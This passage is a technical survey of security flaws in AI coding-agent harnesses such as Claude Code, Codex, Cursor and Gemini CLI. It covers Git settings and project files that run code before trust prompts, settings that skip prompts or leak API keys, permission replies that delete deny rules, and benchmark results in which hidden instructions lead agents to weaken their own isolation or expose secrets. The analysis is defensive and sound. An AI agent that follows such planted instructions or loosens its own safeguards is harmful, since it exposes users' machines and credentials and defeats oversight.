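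The three that coped with layout changes selected a page element directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates. Coordinates are like a Unix path, because something else may be there by the time the agent uses them. An element reference is more like a file descriptor and shares its weakness, because the button can stay the same while the price beside it changes. Some failures were mild. On two of the real websites, an agent failed only because it reported a stock or Bitcoin price that had since changed.

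Jiang and colleagues then had one agent record page changes while the model was thinking and cancel the action if it found any. Failures fell from all 14 cases to none, while telling the model in writing to watch for changes made no measurable difference. The check and the click were still separate operations, about 0.13 seconds apart. If planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, an attacker who picks the best moment has a 0.13/5, or 2.6%, chance of hitting that gap under their simple mathematical model. In tests, the attacker succeeded twice in 1,000 trials of one strategy and three times in 1,000 trials of another.

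Those attackers had to guess when the gap would open, and their low success rate may not last. Dean and Hu's defence also looked safe until Borisov and colleagues found a way to follow the victim's progress. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the gap by accepting an action with a condition, such as the expected price, and carrying it out only if the condition still holds. This would also avoid cancelling actions because an unrelated advertisement refreshed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines the same trade-off in agents that manage infrastructure and measures how precise such guards are.

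### Late checks and stale checks

Protection can also fail because the check comes after the use, a problem people often confuse with TOCTOU. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including the two agent studies above, and attributes TOCTOU races to permission that a system checks once and then trusts forever. It describes a 2025 flaw in Claude Code as following exactly the same pattern, but that flaw let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt.

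But nothing had to change for that flaw to do harm. The check was simply late. The two faults look like this when a project defines an MCP server:

| | Late check | Stale check |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The server starts, then the user answers the trust prompt | The user approves the server, someone changes its file, then the changed server starts |
| If nobody edits the project | The protection still fails | The protection works |
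| Remedy | Move the check before the use | Tie the approval to what the user approved, and check again at the use |

The remedies are not interchangeable. Comparing hashes does not help if the server is already running when the harness compares them. Moving a check earlier can make staleness worse, because it leaves more time for something to change. A trust prompt that appears when a developer first opens a folder is as early as a check can reasonably be, but if the harness remembers the answer for months, every project update makes that answer less reliable. Extension approvals go stale in the same way.

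The ordering requirement covers both faults if a harness treats every changed file as a new input. The old approval then doesn't apply, so the harness has to check the new version before it can have any effect.

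## How did project files run code before the user was asked to trust them?

Trust checks that ran too late turned up repeatedly in Claude Code in 2025 and 2026, and researchers found similar flaws in at least six other coding agents. Usually the harness was doing a routine task, such as using Git to list changed files. The program it called then read a setting in the project's files and ran whatever that setting specified.

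### Asking a program for its version

Yarn is a package manager, a program that installs the libraries a JavaScript project depends on. Early versions of Claude Code ran Yarn to check its version number before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Yarn first reads the project's configuration, which can name plugins to load or a different copy of Yarn to run. A project could therefore run its own code before the user had agreed to trust it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.39. It affected only developers who had Yarn installed, so a tester without Yarn would have seen a normal startup.

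GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) describes a similar problem with the developer's email address in Git's settings. Claude Code looked up the address at startup and inserted it into a shell command. A project's own Git configuration can set that address, so a malicious project could supply an address containing text that the shell would run as a command. Version 1.0.105 stopped Claude Code from executing commands built this way.

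Version 1.0.111 fixed a bug in the trust prompt's code. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that a project's code could run before the user accepted the prompt, and lists a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. A personal blog post, *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026), connects the bug with MCP servers that the project defines. If that is right, the server started before the user answered the prompt. The NVD entry doesn't mention MCP servers, so this detail depends on the blog post.

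### What Sonar found in the startup log

Researchers at Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, took a more systematic approach by logging the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt (Nizry, *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*). One of those commands was `git status`, which lists the files that have changed in a project.

This looks harmless, but in a large project Git can save time by asking a helper program which files have changed. A setting called `core.fsmonitor` names the helper, and Git reads that setting from `.git/config`, a file inside the project folder. Events could therefore happen in this order:

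1. The developer starts Claude Code in a folder that came from a stranger.
2. Claude Code runs `git status`.
3. Git reads the project's configuration and runs the program named there, with the developer's privileges.
4. Claude Code shows the trust prompt.
5. The developer refuses, too late to stop the program.

In version 2.0.34 (November 2025), Anthropic moved `git status` to after the prompt. Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found five other Git commands still running before it. These commands looked up the project's remote address, the developer's email, whether the folder belonged to a Git repository, its recent history, and its *worktrees* (extra working copies of the same project).

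These commands were harder to exploit. Nizry first tried the setting that chooses a program for scrolling through long output, but Git uses that program only when its output goes to a terminal, and Claude Code was capturing the output. Settings that name an external program for comparing files also failed, because the history command ignores them unless the caller asks for them. Two settings worked together. One makes the history command verify signatures, and the other chooses the program that verifies them, so a request for the project's history could run a stranger's program.

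Sonar also found two routes that didn't involve Git. Claude Code's project settings file could define a hook that ran before the trust prompt. It could also name a credential helper, which Claude Code called at startup. Both features are meant to run commands, and the only flaw was that they did so before the user was asked to trust the project. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

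Cloning or downloading a hostile project was enough for an attack through Claude Code's settings file, as Nizry warns, because that file travels with the project like any other. The warning does not hold for the Git route. *Cloning*, Git's normal way of copying a project from a server, creates a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine instead of copying the original. To deliver a hostile Git setting, an attacker has to send the whole folder, for example as a zip archive.

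The early Claude Code cases compare as follows:

| What Claude Code did too early | Project input it relied on | Does a clone deliver it? | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked Yarn for its version | Yarn configuration | Yes | 1.0.39 |
| Put an email address into a shell command | Git configuration | No | 1.0.105 |
| Started MCP servers, according to the blog post | MCP server definitions | Yes | 1.0.111 |
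| Ran `git status` | Git configuration | No | 2.0.34 |
| Ran other Git commands | Git configuration | No | 2.0.71 |
| Ran hooks and a credential helper | Claude Code project settings | Yes | 2.0.71 |

Logging a startup is a good way to find such flaws because it doesn't require anyone to guess which feature is dangerous. But a log records only what happens on one machine with one set of options. It won't show a call to Yarn if Yarn isn't installed, or a Git command that runs only when the user turns on an optional feature.

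### Code editors had already fixed this

Sonar's researchers recognised the problem with `git status` because they had seen it before in code editors. Nizry lists Microsoft's Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 and JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1 as affected. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), Microsoft fixed the problem by running no Git operations until the user trusts the workspace.

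The setting was also public knowledge. Steven (2022), in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, explained how an attacker could abuse it and mentioned a 2019 blog post about a related attack using Git's hooks. According to grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, Steven also recorded that Git's developers regard such settings as features and had no plans to change them. Any program that runs Git in a stranger's folder therefore needs its own safeguards against them.

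In October 2022, Git added a related protection, an optional setting called `safe.bareRepository`. It deals with a second repository hidden inside a project, whereas the agents were opening ordinary repositories with hostile settings. The company grith, which sells a security product for agents, tested the setting on an ordinary repository. A harmless test command ran both under Git's defaults and with the protection switched on. Only blanking `core.fsmonitor` for that call prevented the command from running. grith has an interest in showing that other defences fail, but its test is easy to repeat.

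### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published eight findings, under the name GitSpawn, about seven agents: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, the command-line agent of the code editor Cursor, the open-source agent goose, Alibaba's Qwen Code and xAI's Grok Build. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in each case, a project's Git configuration could name a command that the agent would run outside its sandbox without asking for approval. Four of the eight findings were still unpatched at publication. Manifold said it had also found the pattern in other agents, which it didn't name.

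| Agent | When the command could run | Versions confirmed vulnerable | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 2.1.193 | In place by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | 2.1.252 | Not confirmed |
| Codex | While it collected information from Git | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Not stated | Not stated | Patched, with no advisory found |
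| goose | During its review command, before it contacted a model | All before 1.44.0 | 1.44.0 |
| Hermes | Before the model's first reply | 0.18.2 to 0.21.0 | Code merged on 2 September |
| Qwen Code | Before the user signed in | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Not confirmed |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Not confirmed |

Accounts differ on when the Hermes flaw is triggered. The Hacker News places it before the user accepts the trust prompt, while OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) describes a user who opens the project and then sends a message. Both could be right, because several parts of Hermes call Git automatically. Nous Research, which makes Hermes, hadn't assessed Manifold's report after six attempts to contact it, but Hermes's developers merged a fix the day after publication. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* warns that the 0.21.0 release doesn't include the fix.

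The outcome for Qwen Code and Grok Build is less clear. Alibaba's security team accepted Manifold's report. Qwen Code had reached version 0.26.9 by 7 November, according to FreshPorts' *qwen-code* (2026), but the listing doesn't show whether any release fixed the flaw. xAI closed the Grok Build report as a duplicate of an earlier one, which it had labelled "informative", meaning it didn't count the problem as a vulnerability.

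The same limit on delivery applies here, and pulling a project's later updates doesn't bring in the hostile setting either. The setting therefore can't arrive through the most common way of getting a stranger's code, but it could still arrive in an archive from a client or a folder shared by a colleague. HOL found no public evidence that anyone had used the Hermes flaw in a real attack.

In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same behaviour in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic had restored the old call or added a new one. Paddo found no mention of Git or the trust prompt in the release notes for the repaired versions, so developers who update by hand could not have learned from the notes that the update mattered.

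Paddo also tested version 2.1.259 in a new, untrusted folder, and the project's command didn't run. It did run when paddo called Git directly, so the test was working. But paddo used headless mode, where no trust prompt appears, so the result is only indirect evidence about an interactive launch.

Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates. Paddo infers that other researchers had found the same flaws independently. That fits the startup flaw in Claude Code, which someone else reported on the same day. But Anthropic matched the cloud review flaw to an internal ticket, so the company already knew about it. Either way, the flaws were fairly easy to find, and attackers could presumably have found them too.

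On the day Manifold published, OpenAI released three records about Codex, crediting three unrelated research groups. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers `core.fsmonitor`, and a companion record covers the setting that tells Git where to find its hooks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes how Codex's desktop app inspected a project as soon as the user opened it, which allowed a different pair of Git settings to start a program. The report of that flaw came from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026).

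The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws was worse. CVE-2026-19592 scores 7.3 and CVE-2026-19593 scores 9.8, although both let an attacker's program run with the user's privileges after the user opens a folder. The higher score is meant for an attack over a network that needs no action from the user, but according to the flaw's description, the user must open the attacker's folder.

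### Cursor's worktree setup

Manifold had published another finding about Cursor in August 2026, and in this case an ordinary clone was enough. Cursor's agent can work in a separate worktree, which keeps it away from the files the developer is editing. A new worktree contains no installed libraries or build output, so the agent runs a setup step first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes what happened when a developer used this feature on a new project:

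1. Cursor created the worktree.
2. It read a setup file that came with the project.
3. It passed the contents to a shell, which ran them with the developer's privileges.
4. It asked whether the developer trusted the project.

The setup step also ran with the sandbox disabled, even if the developer had turned the sandbox on. A feature meant to isolate the agent therefore gave the project's commands free access to the machine.

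Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July, and three days later Cursor released a build that ran the setup step only after the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative" and published no advisory. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that the user has to clone or open an attacker's project and that the report hadn't demonstrated a way around workspace trust.

Neither reason is convincing. A trust prompt exists so that people can open a project before deciding whether to trust it, so opening one can't count as the user's mistake. As for workspace trust, Cursor fixed the problem by moving the command to after the trust decision. Manifold also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw in which a project file started an attacker's server. That attack also required the user to open the project, and it still received a severity score of 8.8.

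Cursor shipped the worktree feature, which read a different file but had the same fault, five months after fixing that earlier flaw. The July repair also changed only the order of events. If the developer accepts the prompt, the setup step still runs outside the sandbox, although a documented option lets them skip it.

### Moving a command, blocking a setting or waiting for consent

The vendors fixed these flaws in different ways, and some fixes left much more exposed than others. An attacker can try combining any Git command that a harness runs before the trust prompt with any Git setting that can start a program. Many combinations don't work, as Nizry's failed attempts with the history command showed, but the attacker needs only one that does.

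Moving `git status` to after the trust prompt fixed only that command. With six commands and, say, ten dangerous settings, there are 60 combinations, and removing one command leaves 50. The remaining commands still read the same project file before the prompt. The harness let a stranger's configuration influence programs before the user had agreed to anything, a flaw researchers first noticed with `git status`.

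A program can override individual Git settings each time it calls Git, so it can blank `core.fsmonitor` regardless of what the project's file contains. grith found overrides for that setting and for Git's hooks in Claude Code 2.1.263, along with the 2022 protection. It concludes that Claude Code uses these overrides on every Git call, but it found them by searching the program file for their text, which shows only that they exist. Codex's program file contained no mention of `core.fsmonitor`, so OpenAI seems to have fixed the flaw some other way.

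This method works only if the list of blocked settings is complete and every call uses it. goose's review command overrode a Git setting for displaying file names but not `core.fsmonitor`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), the project's command could therefore run while goose gathered the changes for review. Manifold said that the cloud review flaw in Claude Code used a setting that "the review path does not strip". Paddo notes that Anthropic added this review command after the version that fixed Sonar's findings, so it was another place where settings had to be blocked. Manifold hasn't named the setting, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the overrides in 2.1.263 cover it.

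HOL lists seven parts of Hermes that called Git automatically, including the project snapshot, the web interface and worktree setup. The repair gives them a restricted environment that overrides the settings for file monitors, hooks, credential helpers, pagers and editors. Commands that display differences between files need two more options, because Git has two separate ways to call an outside program for that job, and tests showed that using either option alone left the other route open. The full repair blocked all ten routes that its developers tested.

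Even a complete list would cover only Git. Yarn and every other program that a harness might call at startup have their own configuration. The project may also influence which program runs when the harness calls "git". Datadog Security Labs found that a project the user had already trusted could change the shell's search path so that Claude Code's automatic Git calls ran a file from the project instead.

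Microsoft's fix for Visual Studio Code addresses every case at once, because no Git command runs until the user has agreed to trust the project. Nizry recommends the same wait for anything that executes commands or loads dangerous settings. This approach works as well for Yarn as for Git, and it doesn't require anyone to know which settings are dangerous. The drawback is small, since the harness can't display the current branch while the question is on the screen and has to gather its information about the project a moment later.

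Waiting for consent is therefore the better fix for code that runs before the user trusts a project, but it offers no protection afterwards. Someone may trust a project in order to work on its code without knowing that its Git configuration starts a program. Blocking dangerous settings still helps at that point, so a harness has good reason to do both. However, some developers use these settings legitimately, and blocking them also affects the harness's own Git calls, which would be slower without a file monitor, for example.

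Developers can also accidentally break a rule that nothing runs until the user agrees. Anthropic had moved its Git calls after the prompt by version 2.0.71, but by 2.1.193 a Git call was again running before it. Cursor fixed one command that ran when a folder was opened, then shipped another. In both products, a programmer could apparently start a process without going through a shared check. If every process had to start through one function that refused to run anything until the user agreed, a new feature that tried to start a process too early would fail visibly during development.

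An attacker can also interfere with how the harness decides whether to ask for trust. Claude Code recognised worktrees of projects the user had already trusted by reading a small file in the folder that points to the main repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes how a hostile project could include a false pointer to a folder the victim had trusted, if the attacker knew or could guess its location. Claude Code then skipped the prompt and ran the project's hooks immediately. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84. A harness can avoid the problem by storing its list of trusted folders outside the project and checking any pointer against the main repository's own record of its worktrees.

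## Can untrusted settings switch off or redirect the safeguards?

A harness reads settings to decide which safeguards to start, and some of those settings come from the project that the safeguards are supposed to restrict. A hostile project can therefore change whether the trust prompt appears, where the harness sends its data or how the sandbox starts. These changes can be about as damaging as running code before the prompt.

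### A project that skipped its own trust prompt

The most permissive of Claude Code's permission modes turns off approval checks. Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code worked out the mode from all its settings files, including the project's, and only then decided whether to show the trust prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) describes the result, which amounts to this order of events:

1. The developer opens a stranger's project for the first time.
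2. Claude Code reads the project's settings file, which selects the mode that bypasses permission checks.
3. Claude Code decides whether to show the trust prompt and, because of that mode, skips it.
4. The session starts in the permissive mode, and the developer has not answered any question.

Step 3 was probably reasonable when the developer had chosen the mode, since someone who has turned off permission checks may not want another question. But once Claude Code had merged the settings, the result was the same whether the developer or a stranger had chosen the mode.

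None of the project's code runs in this sequence, so a log of startup commands like Sonar's would have looked normal. The harm comes later, when the model follows an instruction it has read in the project and no approval prompt appears. Developers with automatic updates already had the fix when the flaw became public in March 2026, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026).

Project files could apparently still select the bypass mode after that repair, once the user had accepted the prompt. Anthropic removed the option from project files in version 2.1.257. The later change is sturdier because it still works if a programmer gets the order wrong again.

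### Approving its own servers and redirecting requests

A project could also approve its own MCP servers. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), the Check Point researchers who found the bug, identifies this as the cause of CVE-2025-59536, the trust-prompt bug that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. This confirms the blog post's claim that the bug involved MCP servers.

Claude Code has settings that approve a project's servers in advance, so that team members don't each have to approve them by hand. The project's settings file could contain these settings, so a stranger who wrote the project's files could both define a server and approve it. In the researchers' test, the server's command opened a calculator while the trust prompt was still waiting for an answer.

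Donenfeld and Vanunu then examined a setting that controls where Claude Code sends its model requests. They pointed it at a proxy on their own machine to watch the traffic, and saw several requests go out before they could answer the trust prompt. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages, and each included the developer's full API key, which identifies the account to Anthropic. Because a project could change this setting, it could send the key to an attacker's server before the developer answered the prompt.

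Claude Code was sending its usual startup requests to the wrong address. No command ran, so a sandbox for the agent's commands would not have helped. In version 2.0.65, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from sending any requests until the user accepts the prompt.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives this flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for the skipped prompt. The 5.3 seems too low, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could give an attacker access to a whole team's files in a shared workspace on Anthropic's platform, including files uploaded with other people's keys.

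### Gemini CLI's automatic trust

In headless mode nobody can answer a trust prompt, so the harness's developers have to choose the answer in advance. Before version 0.39.1, Google's Gemini CLI in headless mode automatically trusted any folder it ran in and loaded the folder's settings and environment variables. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 in its April 2026 advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

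Software projects often use agents this way to review *pull requests*, which are changes that other people propose. On a public project anyone can propose one, so the agent may be working in a folder that contains a stranger's files. Google's later record of the flaw, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), places the fault in the code that launches the sandbox. The order of events was roughly as follows:

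1. A stranger proposes a change that includes a settings file for Gemini CLI.
2. The project's build system fetches the change and starts Gemini CLI to review it.
3. Gemini CLI trusts the folder and loads the stranger's environment variables.
4. Gemini CLI uses them in preparing the command that starts the sandbox, and the stranger's code runs on the build machine itself.

The sandbox failed because its startup depended on input that the sandbox was meant to contain. Novee Security, one of the firms that reported the flaw, wrote that the attack worked "before the agent's sandbox even initialized" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model (Kovacs, *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*), so even a model that always recognised hostile instructions would not have stopped it. The MITRE record includes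 a June 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation.

Gemini CLI version 0.39.1 requires explicit trust in headless mode too. It also fixed a second fault, in which the mode that approves actions automatically ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands. As a result, a list that permitted one harmless shell command permitted every shell command.

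The fix leaves much of the security work to the people who run these workflows. If a workflow handles only trusted contributions, Google tells them to set a variable that trusts the folder. If it handles contributions from strangers, Google tells them to follow its hardening guide and then set the same variable. Gemini CLI trusts the folder in both cases, but now only after someone has chosen to trust it.

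Google's two accounts also differ on what happens if nobody sets the variable. According to the advisory, the workflow runs without the project's settings. According to Google's documentation, the run stops with an error, but only if the trust feature is on.

With the feature on, Gemini CLI restricts much more than the project's own files in an untrusted folder. It doesn't connect to any MCP servers or load any custom commands, not even the user's own. The user can't install, update or remove extensions. Gemini CLI also asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. The user probably made these choices with familiar projects in mind, which may justify overriding them in an untrusted folder.

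### The key that the sandbox needs first

Ignoring everything in an untrusted folder caused a different problem. Some developers keep their API key in the project's environment file. If they started Gemini CLI in an untrusted folder and asked for a sandbox, the program did not read the file, found no key and crashed before creating the sandbox.

Gemini CLI developer galz10 (2026) called this a "chicken and egg" paradox in *fix(cli): allow restricted .env loading in untrusted sandboxed folders*. The fix, merged in February 2026, lets Gemini CLI read four named variables from the `.env` file if the user has asked for a sandbox. Two hold API keys, and the others identify a Google Cloud project and its location. Gemini CLI still ignores everything else in the file.

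Google's automated code reviewer found two weaknesses in the first version. The program searched the raw command line, before parsing it, to check whether the user had asked for a sandbox, so text that merely looked like the sandbox option could relax the trust check. The program also didn't filter the values of the four variables, so one of them might contain a command. galz10 narrowed the search and had the program strip dangerous characters from the values.

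That filtering applied to folders that were both untrusted and sandboxed. Headless runs treated every folder as trusted, so they presumably skipped the filtering. That would explain why a project's variables could still reach the sandbox launcher until April.

The four permitted values still come from an untrusted project. A hostile project could supply its own key, and the developer's session would then run on someone else's account. A harness can avoid this by taking keys only from the user's own settings, although that would inconvenience people who keep a separate key for each project.

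### Tighten, but never loosen

Many of these failures couldn't happen if a less trusted source could tighten a safeguard set by a more trusted source but never loosen it. Claude Code's order of precedence doesn't guarantee this, because it ranks a project's shared settings above the developer's general ones.

Suppose a harness can allow an action, ask about it or deny it, and give these outcomes a strictness of 0, 1 and 2. The rule is then to take the highest number that any source supplies:

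effective strictness = max(organisation, user, project)

| User's choice | Project's choice | If the project's file takes precedence | If the strictest choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Ask | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Allow | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The project can raise the result but can't lower it. The order in which the harness reads the files doesn't change the maximum, so a programmer has fewer chances to make an ordering mistake. The harness still has to read the trusted files before it acts.

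Claude Code combines the permission rules from all its settings files, and a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it (Fei, Fei and colleagues, *When Answering Is Administering*, 2026). But a project's allow rule can remove the prompt that Claude Code normally shows for an action no rule covers, so Claude Code has to wait until the user trusts the project before it applies such rules.

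Some settings, such as server addresses, can't be ranked by strictness, so the rule couldn't have prevented the leak of API keys. A hook that runs a security scanner adds a check, but it also runs a program that the project chose. For settings like these, the harness has to ignore the project's value or wait for consent. The list in Anthropic's settings reference of which files may set each key is a good place to enforce such limits.

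According to Anthropic, an organisation can also use a managed settings file to turn off Claude Code's bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files.

### Permission replies that rewrite the policy

Fei and colleagues show that the rule also has to cover changes made during a session. Many developers let something else answer permission prompts, such as a security plugin, a company's approval service or a phone app. In Claude Code, the reply to a prompt can also change the permission rules. This is meant to let someone answer "always allow this", but a reply can also delete one of the developer's deny rules.

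Claude Code checked only changes that added or replaced allow rules, and some routes skipped even that check. Deleting a deny rule arguably needs more scrutiny than adding an allow rule, because deny rules override allow rules and deleting one can permit something the developer had forbidden. In the experiments, a service approved a harmless command and attached the deletion of a deny rule to its approval. The agent then read a file that the developer had protected.

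The attack worked in all six runs on each route Fei and colleagues tested, and in all 24 runs where a real model chose the actions. It never worked when the service sent the same approval without the deletion. Claude Code's strict sandbox didn't help, because it takes its limits from the same rules. A deny rule in the managed settings stayed in place every time. The attack still worked on version 2.1.327, the latest release when they wrote the paper.

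This risk is narrower than that of opening a hostile project, because the attacker has to be someone whose replies the harness accepts. But a downloaded project can include a skill whose hook answers prompts, and the hook becomes active once the developer agrees to use the skill. Of 70 tools that relay prompts to a phone, web page or chat, five, including Anthropic's Remote Control, passed on rule changes written at the other end.

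Fei and colleagues turn the tighten-only rule into a theorem. Let D(R) be the set of actions that some check refuses under policy R. If the harness doesn't record who wrote each rule, it can safely accept a change from R to R′ only if

D(R′) ⊇ D(R)

so that everything refused before is still refused afterward. Without records of authorship, any rule might be the developer's, and the harness has to protect them all.

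With such records, "never loosen" is stricter than necessary, because a plugin can safely remove restrictions that it added itself. However, a plugin could still remove the developer's restrictions if the harness allows every change that either permits nothing new or removes only the plugin's own rules. The plugin could add a copy of the developer's deny rule, delete the original while the copy still blocks the action, and then delete the copy. The harness can prevent this by checking that the set of actions refused by the developer's own rules never shrinks, which would stop the plugin from deleting the original.

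Of thirteen permission designs tested in ten agent systems, five kept the developer's restrictions, seven did not, and Codex gave a mixed result. Codex's permission check held, but a saved approval for Python also let later Python commands run outside the sandbox. The same allow rule was harmless to one safeguard but loosened another, so a harness has to check a rule change against every safeguard that uses the rule before classifying the change as "tightening".

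Two of the failed designs saved an "always" answer too broadly and ranked it too high. In Gemini CLI, when a developer approved one Git command and saved the answer for future sessions, the tool approved every Git command with a priority of 950. The developer's rule against `git push` held at priority 950 or above and failed at 949 or below, so the developer's own answer could override the rule without an attacker. Gemini CLI handles extensions much better. It discards any allow rules they bring, labels the remaining rules with the extension's name, and removes only those rules when the extension stops.

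The theory predicted all thirteen outcomes. For four designs, though, Fei and colleagues only read the source code or the policy model, so the prediction and the result weren't very independent. The stronger evidence comes from five predictions that they wrote down before running the systems.

A single check at the point where Claude Code applies rule changes stopped the attack on every route tested. The check would probably disrupt few plugins, since only two of 2,227 marketplace plugins sent rule changes. It must cover the sandbox's allow rules as well as its deny rules. In 20,000 simulated runs, protecting only the deny rules led to the loss of one of the developer's sandbox restrictions more than a third of the time.

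### Agents persuaded to change settings

A harness can load every file in the right order and still end up with bad settings if the agent writes them. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily this happens. Each of its 128 cases combines an ordinary user request with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent handles during the task, such as a setup guide or a plugin's description. The tests cover 14 pairings of six models with three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot).

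The attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the combination. Bai and colleagues divide the cases into six phases of a harness's operation, and configuration was the most vulnerable phase on all three harnesses. Its cases involve setting up connections, credentials and policies. In these cases, hostile guidance can lead an agent to weaken isolation or expose a secret while doing a job the user asked for. The phase has only 22 cases, so it is uncertain how much more vulnerable it is than the others.

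The HarnessRisk results are weak evidence about loading order, because a harness with a perfect startup sequence could still do badly on the test. The attacker in the test can't change protected files directly and has to work through the agent, whereas the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI took effect before the model had done anything.

The harness still made a large difference. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw and 12.6% on Nanobot. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the outcomes, and its judgments of attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample.

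If an agent is persuaded to weaken the safeguards in the user's own settings file, the harness will treat the change as the user's choice at the next launch and apply it before any trust prompt. The tighten-only rule doesn't protect against this, because the looser value now comes from a trusted source. The harness therefore has to keep the agent from writing to the files that define its safeguards, or ask the user to confirm any change that loosens them.

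## What does a user permit by accepting a trust prompt?

Suppose a harness runs nothing from a project until the user accepts the trust prompt. When the user presses Enter to accept, the project's MCP servers start, its session-start hooks run and its environment variables take effect, all before any instruction reaches the model. This satisfies the ordering requirement because the prompt came first. But the user allowed all of it with one keypress and may not have known that the project contained any of it.

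Snowflake's documentation for its desktop agent, CoCo, is unusually clear about what trusting a folder permits. The project's hooks, MCP servers, skills, instructions and file access all stay off until the user trusts the folder. The chat window also stays off, so anyone who wants to use the agent in that folder has to allow all of these.

### TrustFall

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published TrustFall, its study of four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Adversa reports that all four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. The servers ran outside any sandbox, so they could read the user's passwords, keys and other projects. All four agents preselected the answer that grants trust, so pressing Enter was enough to accept.

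The prompts differed in how much they told the user:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Many Gemini CLI users would never have seen its more informative prompt, which is off by default.

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code and an option to trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. Version 2.1.129, which Adversa tested, had neither. Its prompt read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with a note that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server can read files anywhere the user can.

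The TrustFall project's settings file approved the project's own MCP server, which avoided Claude Code's separate approval prompt for MCP servers. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code ignores such approvals in a folder the user hasn't trusted, which implies that they still take effect once the user accepts the trust prompt.

Claude Code was stricter about project settings that would turn off permission checks than about those that would start an MCP server. In the version Adversa tested, it followed the trust prompt with a red warning that had "No, exit" preselected. Adversa argues that MCP servers should get the stricter treatment, because a server runs immediately, whereas turning off permission checks does nothing until the model chooses an action. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the extra warning was defence in depth.

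In automated runs, Anthropic's official GitHub action, which runs Claude Code in a project's build system, enabled the project's MCP servers without anyone having to accept a prompt. When Adversa tested this on its own repository, the MCP server sent the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address within seconds of the run starting.

### Two ways around a review of hooks

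Developers who inspect a project before trusting it may focus on hooks and skills, which have had the most publicity. Datadog Security Labs researchers looked for other ways to run code after a user accepts the trust prompt but before they give the first instruction (*Before the first prompt*, 2026).

Codex asks the user to review a project's hooks separately, but it started an MCP server defined in the project's settings as soon as the user opened the trusted project. The server had no separate review, even though a local MCP server, like a hook, is a command specified in the project.

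The Claude Code test used the *search path*, the list of folders where the computer looks for a program when given only its name. A trusted project's settings could put one of the project's folders first on this list, so Claude Code's usual Git calls at startup ran a file named "git" from the project. That file could then pass each request to the real Git, so Claude Code would keep working normally. Neither test required a reply from the model or an approved shell command.

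Anthropic has closed part of this route. Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code on Windows has skipped relative entries in the search path when it starts programs such as Git. A relative entry is read from the current folder, so an attacker can use one without knowing where the developer will save the project. The release note mentions only Windows, while Datadog's example used a Unix-style path.

### Why a list of forbidden variables is never complete

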